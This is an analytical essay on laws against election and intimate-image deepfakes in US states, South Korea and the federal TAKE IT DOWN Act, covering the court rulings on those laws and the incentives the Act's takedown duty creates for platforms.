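Texas and California passed the first of these laws in 2019. The Texas law, SB 751, makes it an offence under the state's *Election Code* to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The law has no exception for satire, though a satirist who expects viewers to get the joke does not intend to deceive them. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

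The Texas offence is easy to avoid. It does not cover sound recordings, still pictures, or people who share a video that somebody else made, and it applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election. In 2023 the Texas Legislature considered a bill that would have extended this period to 90 days, but it remains 30.

California's law is civil. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) forbids anyone to distribute materially deceptive images, audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election. The ban applies only if the distributor acts with actual malice, which means knowing that the material is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. The distributor must also aim either to harm the candidate's reputation or to win or cost the candidate votes by deceiving people. The bill replaced an older rule that required photographs with a candidate's image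 pasted in to carry a notice that they were not accurate.

California's law applies only if a reasonable person would take the fake for authentic and get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the unaltered original. Removing a pimple would not change the impression enough, but slowing down a speech so that the speaker sounds drunk might. Somebody did this to a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in May 2019. That fake needed no AI, and the law's wording does not require it.

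AB 730 exempts satire, parody and anything with a notice that it "has been manipulated". It also exempts broadcasters paid to run an advertisement, and news organisations that tell their audience the material may not be authentic. Only the candidate shown in the fake can sue, and must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil lawsuits.

There seems to be no reported prosecution under the Texas offence and no reported judgment under the California law. The laws may have deterred people, or there may have been few fakes to punish. Candidates in California also probably saw little point in suing, since a trial would normally finish long after the vote. Marc Berman, who wrote the California law, AB 730, described it at a hearing as "the floor", according to a CalMatters transcript. Nobody wrote in to oppose extending the law for the California Senate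 Judiciary Committee's *AB 686 (Berman)* (2026) hearing. The governor signed the extension in September, and the law now runs until January 2031.

The Texas offence looks less secure. In 2024 the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring provision of the same section in the case of John Stafford, a Democratic activist accused of sending text messages that appeared to come from Republican candidates. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) concludes that states cannot prohibit political messages that are merely misleading. The deepfake offence requires an intent to deceive, which may help it survive a challenge, but it also contains the struck-down provision's phrase about injuring a candidate or influencing the result.

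### Broader laws in Minnesota, California and Hawaii

Minnesota passed its law in May 2023, after image and voice generators had become cheap and easy to use. In September 2024 California added AB 2839, which lets people sue over deceptive election material, and AB 2655, which put duties on social media platforms. Hawaii enacted Act 191 the same year. The table compares the laws that apply to the people who make or share a fake.

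| | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 | Minnesota | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days before an election | 60 days before | 90 days before, later extended | 120 days before, and in some cases 60 days after | February to the general election, in even years |
| Conduct | Creating a video and causing its publication | Distributing | Sharing, or agreeing to share | Distributing | Distributing |
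| Knowledge that it is fake | Intent to deceive | Actual malice | "Knows or reasonably should know" | Knowledge and malice | Recklessness |
| Effect on the election | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the outcome | Risk of harming a candidate or changing votes |
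| Satire | No exception | Exempt | No exception | Exempt only with a set notice | Exempt only with a notice |
| Consequence | Prosecution | Lawsuit by the candidate | Prosecution, and loss of office | Lawsuit by any recipient, among others | Prosecution |

The later laws apply for longer periods and require less knowledge that the material is fake. Minnesota's phrase "reasonably should know" covers a person who believes a video is genuine if a more careful person would have realized it was fake. The law also requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the election, but this excludes few people, since most who share a damaging video of a politician shortly before an election hope it will lose the politician votes. Someone who is fooled by a fake and forwards it to friends with that hope could therefore be committing a crime.

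AB 2839 requires malice but not intent to deceive a voter or change a result. The material only has to be "reasonably likely" to do damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) notes that the law also protects election officials, voting machines and ballots, which none of the other laws mentions. This matters because a fake video of ballot-stuffing may not show a candidate.

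California's AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive, digitally altered election content (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). Platforms with at least a million users in California had to take down the most damaging fakes within 72 hours of a report. A candidate who got no answer to a report within 36 hours, or disagreed with the answer, could go to court. Satire was exempt, but platform staff would have had to recognise it.

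### A parody of Kamala Harris

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then Vice President. An AI-generated voice resembling hers called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video "PARODY" and added a note that sounds or images had been significantly edited or digitally generated. Elon Musk shared it without the label on X, which he owns. Governor Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed the two California bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

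Kohls posted the video 102 days before the election. That was too early for the Texas law, AB 730 and the 90-day period in Minnesota's original text. Minnesota had just extended its ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and the Democratic convention opened on 19 August, so the amended law might have applied. All five laws apply to a video posted in the last month of a campaign.

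| Law | Kohls posts the video with his label | Somebody else reposts it without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 | Lawful, since he did not intend to deceive | Lawful, since that person did not create it |
| California AB 730 | Exempt as parody | Probably exempt, since the video is still a parody |
| Minnesota | Lawful, according to the federal appeals court | Arguably a crime |
| California AB 2839 | Unclear | Probably unlawful if the person acts with malice |
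| Hawaii Act 191 | Probably lawful, if the notice is clear enough | Probably a crime if the person is reckless |

The label protects Kohls under most of these laws, but not people who share his joke. Once a video is on a social network, its maker cannot control whether the label stays with it, and more people saw this one through Musk than through Kohls. The broader laws therefore put ordinary fans of satire most at risk, who are less likely than Kohls to know the law or have a lawyer.

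It is less clear how AB 2839 applies to Kohls's own video. His label lacked the wording the law requires for parody. But the law covers only material that a reasonable person would take for authentic, and hardly anybody would believe that Harris had called herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, California's lawyers could not tell the court whether the video broke the law.

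### AB 2655 and Section 230

Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento heard Kohls's case together with lawsuits by X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site. On 5 August 2025 he ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's posts (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). The challengers had also argued that the law violated free speech, but he did not rely on that argument.

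A law that orders a platform to take down a user's post, and lets people sue if it does not, penalises the platform for continuing to publish the post. Section 230 overrides state laws that do this, so California's AB 2655 would still have failed with a narrower definition of a deepfake or a better exception for satire. Congress would have to change federal law before California could enforce such a law.

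The state may be able to punish whoever posted the fake, if it can find them, but it cannot make the platform remove the video before the vote. AB 2655 was due to take effect in January 2025, but California agreed not to enforce it while the case continued, so nobody knows how many lawful posts the platforms would have removed.

### AB 2839 and the joke with a disclaimer

Mendez had already blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. On 29 August 2025 he applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the challengers. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that California had not chosen the least restrictive way of protecting them.

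AB 2839 required no actual harm. Defamation law already allows lawsuits over false statements that damage a person's reputation, but AB 2839 also covered material that was merely likely to hurt a candidate's "electoral prospects", which could describe nearly all effective campaigning. Mendez also found viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as worse than ordinary content regulation. The law banned fakes that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed ones that made the same candidate look heroic.

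The judge also objected that so many people could sue. Any recipient of a deceptive video could go to court, including a political opponent of the person who posted it. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, explains that the judge feared malicious lawsuits from these "censorship czars".

California replied that satirists only had to add a notice. But the notice had to be at least as large as the largest text in the video and stay on screen for the whole video. Kohls's lawyers said it would not fit on his videos, and on a phone it could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for satire would "kill the joke". In October 2024 he had thought a narrower labelling rule might be constitutional, so his objection was partly to the size of the label. However, satire often works by imitating something so closely that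 viewers take a second to notice, and a label of any size interferes with that.

Mendez also held that the law was too vague and found that no part of it could stand alone. But his order protects only the named challengers, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that federal judges may generally protect only the parties before them. California can still enforce AB 2839 against everyone else, although anyone it sued could cite his reasoning. The state has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which was still considering the case at the end of June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled since.

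California amended its law when the governor signed AB 502 on 19 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026). The July 2025 version of the bill would have exempted satire without a notice if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire. It would also have let the people shown in a fake sue, instead of its recipients, and cut the notice in a video to 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is smaller. On a standard high-definition video that is about 43 pixels, or one line of fairly small text. These changes address the judge's objections about satire and lawsuits, but that version kept the test of likely harm to a candidate's prospects, which he also disliked.

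### Hawaii and Montana

In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing Act 191, in a case brought by the Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident. O'Brien planned to post an AI-generated picture of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, and pictures of Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". Park's reasoning was much like Mendez's. She accepted the state's interest in honest elections but found the law broader than necessary (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*).

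Her alternatives were more practical than his. Hawaii could publish its own corrections, keep a public database of deceptive material, and teach voters to recognise fakes. Calvert treats this as sound First Amendment law and adds *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. That case is a good precedent for the Babylon Bee but a less obvious one for a fake that nobody recognises as a joke, because Hustler's parody was so outrageous that readers could not have taken it as fact.

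In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred Montana officials from enforcing the state's AI campaign ad law against the political action committee Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinates its advertising. The law forbids using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position, but exempts advertisements that carry a disclaimer. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the committee had already faced complaints and action by the state's Commissioner of Political Practices during the primary. Watters therefore considered its fear of enforcement legitimate. This is a rare case in which officials had acted under one of these laws before a judge stopped them. The order let the committee run its planned advertisements in the general election.

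### Minnesota's law stays in force

Kohls also sued Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted the Harris video without a label. Minnesota's law is in some ways the harshest in the table, since it allows a convicted candidate to be removed from office and has no exception for parody. It remains in effect, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

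In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a trial judge's refusal to block Minnesota's law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reprints the main passages of the ruling. The court held that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not threaten him. It covers only fakes "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe them, and his videos did not qualify because he labeled them as parody. The ruling helps satirists who label their work, because Minnesota's officials would now find it difficult to argue that the law covers labeled parodies.

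Kohls also argued that fear of the law would stop other people from sharing his videos and so reduce his income. The court wanted evidence, and the only relevant figure in the record was that people had retweeted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. That figure is weak evidence either way, because most of the sharing probably happened soon after 26 July, and few of the people sharing the video were probably thinking about Minnesota law. But the burden was on Kohls, and he had not shown that the law had deterred anyone.

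Franson did have standing, because her unlabelled repost was arguably a crime, but she lost because she waited 16 months to sue. She had known about the law since May 2023, when she voted for it.

The judges emphasised that they had not decided the merits. The Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). X argued in 2025 that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law, but in December the trial judge, Laura Provinzino, ruled that X lacked standing to bring that claim because it had not shown that it ever shares deepfakes with the intent to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X is "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes.

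The intent requirement that makes prosecution of X unlikely also makes it hard for X to challenge the law. X filed an amended complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss that too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s X lawsuit alleges Minnesota’s ‘deepfake’ ban censors free speech*, thought that the law was generally sound and that limiting it to 90 days made it easier to defend. The rulings in California and Hawaii make that view harder to hold, though neither binds a court in Minnesota.

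### How much harm the fakes did

The clearest American example came in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules about misleading caller ID. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

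The 2019 statutes would not have been much help. The Texas law covers only video, and California's covers attempts to deceive people into voting for or against a candidate, which does not clearly include telling them to stay at home. Minnesota's law would have applied if the voice was realistic enough.

In December 2024, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Some of these were useful, such as Venezuelan journalists' use of AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that for each of the 39 deceptive cases, making something similar with a photo editor, a video editor or an actor would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

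On their estimates, somebody could have made all of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. This weakens the case for laws that apply only to AI, and AB 730's broader wording looks sensible by comparison. AI may still have made a difference, because a few hundred dollars is trivial to a campaign but may stop a teenager, and the cost of 1,000 fakes matters more than the cost of one. The collection also contained only fakes that journalists had noticed. Meta, which has an interest in the answer, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on election, political and social topics during the main elections of 2024.

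Newer cases are more troubling, though they are individual incidents. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed it, Connolly denounced it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. In the same month, the campaign arm of US Senate Republicans released a fake video, with a small AI label, of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had actually said to a reporter. It is unclear whether a statute that forbids showing a person in "speech or conduct" that did not happen would cover that video, since the quotation was real but the scene was not.

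Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry more about invented evidence than about fake advertisements. They describe an example from California's June 2026 primary, in which, according to the registrar of Los Angeles County, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting so that it seemed to support claims of fraud. Most of the state laws protect only candidates or other individuals, so they don't cover this kind of fake. AB 2839 does cover ballots and voting equipment, and California could have enforced it against anyone who had not joined the lawsuit, but there is no report that it did. There does not yet seem to be a count of deepfakes in the November 2026 midterms to compare with the 78 from 2024.

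### Whether a reply comes too late

American courts have long preferred counter-speech, meaning that people should answer a lie with the truth instead of asking the state to suppress it. The states' best argument is that counter-speech can come too late. A lie released two days before a vote may reach millions of people before any correction does, and nobody can rerun the election for the voters who believed it. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. The country's pre-election silence was restricting campaigning and news coverage at the time. Šimečka's party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason, and it would be very hard to show.

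In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the source of the American counterspeech doctrine, Justice Brandeis wrote that the remedy is more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. Minnesota tried to show that there is not enough time by submitting statements from two experts, who concluded that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. The judge excluded the statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, because it cited an article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help draft the statement and had not checked the references.

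Mendez and Park answered that there are faster replies than a press conference. Users of X can attach a correction to a misleading post through Community Notes, and Mendez also mentioned X's chatbot, Grok. Their answer is optimistic about the last evening before a vote, because a note appears only after enough users agree on it, and it does not help people who saw the video on another site. Chatbots also make mistakes about recent events.

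The laws' dates are a better answer to the argument that a fake may appear too late for a reply. A ban aimed at that danger needs to cover only the last few days before an election. AB 2839 covers 120 days before any election in California. With a primary on 2 June 2026 and a general election on 3 November, that was 240 days of the year, not counting any days afterwards. Hawaii's period lasted about nine months. For most of that time a candidate could have replied, so the argument about time does not justify the breadth of either law. It better supports Minnesota's amended law, because part of that law's period begins with absentee voting, and a voter who has already sent in a ballot may be unable to change it.

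Speed is a problem for the laws as well. Even when a court gives a deepfake case priority, somebody has to find the person responsible, file papers and persuade a judge, while a candidate can deny a video within the hour. Counter-speech suited Connolly's case because everyone could see that she was still running. Šimečka had to deny a private conversation, which is harder to disprove. Evidence on whether video is especially persuasive is mixed. In experiments by the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, a deepfake of a political scandal deceived people about as often as the same false story in text or audio.

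### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea enforces a similar ban. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has forbidden anyone to make, edit or distribute realistic AI-generated video, images or sound for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Before that period, people may use such material if they label it. Violating the ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, roughly $7,000 to $36,000.

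South Korea's ban does not require deception, harm or intent to mislead, so it is much broader than any of the American laws. It even covers fakes that candidates make of themselves. In 2022 Yoon Suk-yeol won the presidency with the help of "AI Yoon", an openly artificial version of himself that answered voters' questions. Under the present law his campaign would have had to switch it off three months before polling day.

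The National Election Commission searches for violations and asks websites to delete them. It reported 388 cases around the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 around the presidential election of June 2025. The increase is partly due to better and cheaper tools, and probably also to a more thorough search. Nearly all cases ended in a request for deletion and only a handful led to a criminal complaint, which suggests that a state with the power to order removals will use it far more often than it prosecutes. The figures count malicious fakes together with supporters' flattering cartoons, so they can't be used to measure how much deception the ban prevented.

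The best-known complaint about satire involved a video made without AI, which the deepfake ban therefore did not cover. The short video appeared in February 2024 and showed Yoon confessing that his government had ruined the country. Its title described it as fictional, and its maker had cut and rearranged a real campaign speech. The communications regulator still ordered platforms to block it, and the police opened a defamation investigation. Free speech groups objected that the authorities were protecting the president from mockery. Mendez and Park feared this kind of enforcement, but the authorities did not need a deepfake law for it here.

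## Laws on intimate deepfakes: from Virginia in 2019 to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

Election deepfake laws keep failing in court because fakes of politicians are usually political speech. That argument is much harder to make for a fake nude of a private person. Such a picture is usually called a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a sexual or nude image of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. By 2019 most American states punished people who shared real ones, and some then extended their laws to synthetic ones.

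### Virginia and California in 2019

Virginia banned the malicious sharing of nude pictures in 2014. An amendment that took effect on 1 July 2019 extended the ban to nude images created or altered using a person's picture, if the person is recognisable by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The law covers images "created by any means whatsoever", so it applies to both AI-generated images and handmade collages.

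Virginia forbids sharing or selling an intimate deepfake, but not making one. The law applies only if the offender acts maliciously, intends to coerce, harass or intimidate, and knows or has reason to know that he has no authority to share the image. The maximum penalty is 12 months in jail and a fine of $2,500. Internet and email providers are not responsible for what their customers send. The law has no exception for news, art or satire, but the intent requirement is meant to protect them.

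That requirement also leaves out much harmful sharing. A schoolboy who posts a fake nude to torment his classmate is clearly guilty, but he has a defence if he posts it to impress his friends and hopes that she never hears of it. Men who trade fakes of actresses on web forums also have a defence, since most of them do not want to intimidate anyone.

In 2019 California also passed AB 602, introduced by Marc Berman, who wrote the state's election deepfake law. It lets the person depicted in a sexually explicit fake sue. Someone who makes and discloses a fake is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had not consented, while someone who only passes on another person's fake is liable only if they actually knew. "Disclose" means making the material available to the public, so sending it to one friend may not count. The law also uses the term "an audiovisual work",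 which describes a film better than a single picture.

Under AB 602, consent requires a written agreement that describes the material and is signed by the person depicted, who can usually withdraw within three business days. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. The consent rule makes most sense for film studios, which can digitally place an actress's face on a body double. The law exempts reports to the police, legal proceedings, matters of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and constitutionally protected commentary. A sexual fake is not newsworthy merely because its subject is famous, and labelling it as fake is no defence.

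As passed in 2019, AB 602 allowed a victim to claim between $1,500 and $30,000 without proving a financial loss, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. But the victim had to identify the defendant first, and many people who post these pictures are anonymous. Suing the website instead was also difficult. According to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), states focused on the act of sharing because Section 230 was a major barrier to holding platforms liable.

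### Why courts upheld bans on sharing real images

The Minnesota Supreme Court gave one of the fullest defences of these laws in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, where he found a video of her having sex with someone else. He threatened to release it, and the video was sent to 44 people and posted online. Minnesota's law made it a crime to intentionally share a sexual image of an identifiable person if the sharer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person did not consent to the sharing and had reasonably expected privacy when the image was made or obtained.

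A lower court had found the law overbroad, partly because it did not require an intent to cause harm. The Supreme Court disagreed. It declined to put such images in a new category of unprotected speech, and asked whether the law could survive strict scrutiny. It accepted that the state had a compelling interest, given evidence that victims suffer severe psychological harm, lose jobs and sometimes kill themselves. It also found the law narrow enough, because it covered only private sexual images shared without consent and had seven exceptions, including one for images of legitimate public interest. The court did not consider lawsuits an adequate substitute, since they cannot recall an image that thousands of people have copied.

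The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists six states whose highest courts have upheld such laws: Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont. Most of these courts applied strict scrutiny, the same standard that the election laws in California and Hawaii failed to meet.

### Whether the reasoning carries over to fakes

The privacy argument does not apply well to deepfakes. Casillas exposed something true that his former girlfriend had kept private. A fake made from a public holiday photograph reveals no secret, because the nudification program has no information about the body under the clothes. Nor was there a private occasion on which the classmate could have expected privacy.

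The argument about harm applies much better to deepfakes. A woman whose colleagues receive a convincing sexual video of her suffers much the same humiliation whether or not the events took place, and she may struggle to persuade an employer that they did not. The state can also argue that a fake resembles defamation, because it conveys a false and damaging claim about a real person. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to let the government punish lies merely for being lies. But the justices distinguished lies that cause someone a specific injury, as a sexual fake usually does.

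Laws against intimate deepfakes are harder to defend when the picture is labelled as fake. The label prevents deception, so the state cannot compare the picture to defamation and has to justify the law by the humiliation alone. California's 2019 law covers labelled fakes anyway. A court would probably accept that the victim has a real complaint, but the Supreme Court has often protected humiliating speech, including the *Hustler* parody of Jerry Falwell. The best precedent for these laws is probably the appeals courts' refusal to protect altered sexual pictures of real children, but no court has had to extend that rule to adults.

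### The federal crime

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts how, in October 2023, classmates used nudification tools on public photographs of two high school students. The students' families asked Congress for a federal law, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

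The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two parts. The first, which took effect at once, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image online. For a fake of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- The picture is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one.
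- The person shown did not consent to its publication. Agreeing to its creation, or sending it to somebody, is not enough.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The last element closes the gap in Virginia's law. A man who trades fakes of an actress can be guilty if she is harmed, even if he hoped she would never find out.

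For a fake of a minor, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. They do not have to prove harm or lack of consent. The Act leaves out pictures that count as child pornography or as obscene images of child abuse, because those carry heavier penalties under older laws. Unlike those laws, it clearly covers plain nudes, because its definition includes uncovered genitals and female nipples. The schoolboy would therefore now commit a federal crime by publishing the fake of his fifteen-year-old classmate, and he would still commit one, under the provision for adults, if she were 18.

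| | Virginia, 2019 | California AB 602, 2019 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, fakes of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Sharing or selling | Disclosing to the public | Publishing online |
| Intent or harm | Malice, and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Intentional disclosure | Intent to harm, or actual harm |
| Public-interest exception | None | Public concern, political or newsworthy work, protected commentary | Public concern |
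| Notice saying that it is fake | Not mentioned | No defence | Unclear |
| Consequence | Up to 12 months in jail | Lawsuit by the person shown | Up to two years in prison |

The maximum sentence is three years if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. The Act exempts police and intelligence work, good-faith reports of a crime, legal proceedings, attempts to help the person shown, and medical, scientific and educational purposes. It also exempts people who publish images of themselves.

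The Act does not make it an offence to create a fake and keep it. Showing the fake to one person may not be an offence either, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read the word as requiring disclosure to the public, which would exclude a private message, although one federal court has read it more broadly in a different part of the same statute. The definition of an intimate image also excludes pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, so posting a fake of a classmate in a bikini does not break this law.

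The criminal part poses little risk to the dress designer or the satirist. The designer's model consented and is clothed. The satirist could probably rely on the exception for matters of public concern, even if the image showed the finance minister naked. Miers is more worried about the risk to lawful pornography. The phrase about what a person has "voluntarily exposed" in a "commercial setting" seems meant to protect it, but she finds the wording ambiguous.

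### The duty to remove within 48 hours

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the second part of the Act since 19 May 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. This part applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, and to sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular business. It exempts broadband providers, email, and sites such as newspapers, where users' comments are incidental.

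A removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent, and contact details. An authorised person, such as a parent, can send it. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Platforms usually find copies with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. An exact hash changes if a single pixel is altered, while a perceptual hash still matches after small changes such as compression. The FTC's guidance for businesses suggests sharing hashes with StopNCII.org, a service through which other platforms can block the same picture. This greatly helps genuine victims, but a single mistaken removal can also spread to other sites.

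The Act's removal duty is broader than its criminal offense. Prosecutors must prove harm or an intent to harm, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has neither condition. In July 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. Nobody would convict its makers under the Act, but if a viewer uploaded the clip to a video site and the White House sent a signed request, the platform would have two days to decide whether it had to remove the clip.

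Whether the removal duty covers fakes is uncertain. The Act's criminal part distinguishes between "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service points out that a court might conclude that Congress had left fakes out. A court might equally reason that a forgery is a kind of intimate depiction, because the Act defines it as one. The FTC tells platforms that fakes are covered, but no court has ruled on the question.

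Section 230 may also limit enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. California's AB 2655 failed because it was a state law that conflicted with Section 230, a federal one. Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes, but it did not write a Section 230 exception into the Act. A platform sued by the FTC could therefore argue that Section 230 still protects it, and the FTC would answer that the newer law implies an exception.

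### What a platform gains by removing

A platform that misses a valid removal request can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no liability. Suppose that keeping a lawful post is worth $1 to the platform, keeping an unlawful one is worth nothing, and the FTC always collects the full penalty. If p is the chance that a request is valid, keeping the post is worth (1 − p) × $1 − p × $53,088 on average, and removing it is worth zero. Removing the post is the better choice once p exceeds 1 in 53,089, or about 0.002%. Under these assumptions, even a platform that was 99.9% sure a request was invalid would do better to comply.

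The sum leaves out the chance of getting caught, which changes the answer a lot:

| Chance that a missed valid request leads to the full penalty | Removal pays once the chance that the request is valid exceeds |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |

It also leaves out several other things. The Act punishes a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives some room for honest mistakes, and the FTC can collect this kind of penalty only from a company that knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. A platform known for deleting its users' work may lose users. But checking a request costs money. If a moderator earns $20 an hour, a check that takes more than three minutes costs more than the post is worth, so the platform has little reason to find out whether the request is genuine, even when it suspects it isn't.

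The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms from liability for wrongful removals only when they act on facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that deleted everything without looking might not qualify. That probably matters little, because terms of service usually let a company remove what it likes, and Section 230 already blocks most lawsuits by users whose posts were removed.

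### The critics and their opponents

Critics usually compare the Act with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which also has platforms remove material on request. Under the DMCA, a user can send a counter-notice, and the platform must normally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. The Act also does not require platforms to check who the complainant is.

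The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) argues that powerful people will use the Act to remove lawful speech they dislike, and that 48 states already had criminal laws to protect victims. Trump encouraged this fear when he told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

Critics also fear that messaging companies will comply with the Act by scanning messages on users' phones or giving up end-to-end encryption. With this encryption, only the people in a conversation can read the messages, so the company running the service cannot look for a picture or its copies. The Act exempts email but not messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging platforms among those covered. Companies could argue that a private message is not "published", that a service that can't see its messages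 has no "known" copies, and that the Act requires only a reasonable effort. But these readings are untested, and a company might prefer to weaken encryption for everybody, as many did under the 1990s export rules. The FTC has not publicly demanded such a change from anyone.

Supporters emphasize the harm that delay does to victims. At a hearing in Dallas, a woman described checking the internet every day for months to see whether her photographs had returned, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*. A counter-notice process modeled on copyright law would let the person who posted a picture get it restored unless the victim filed a lawsuit. Strict identity checks would require a teenage victim to send her documents to the site hosting the picture. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson presents the removal duty as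 recourse for people, especially children, who previously had none under the law. The FTC's guidance advises platforms to explain why they have refused a request, which implies that they may refuse one.

These answers are fairly convincing on copyright-style counter-notices but less so on false requests. Congress could have penalised only people who knowingly lie, although some victims might still have been afraid to complain. It could also have allowed appeals while the picture stayed offline.

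Not all victims' advocates support the removal duty. Feiner (2026), in *America’s dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, interviewed Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse. Franks expects the government to enforce the duty against platforms it dislikes but not against its friends. She is suspicious of the large technology companies' support for the law and fears that they do not expect anyone to enforce it against them. If she is right, the first row of the table applies to some platforms and the last row to others.

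### What copyright removals suggest

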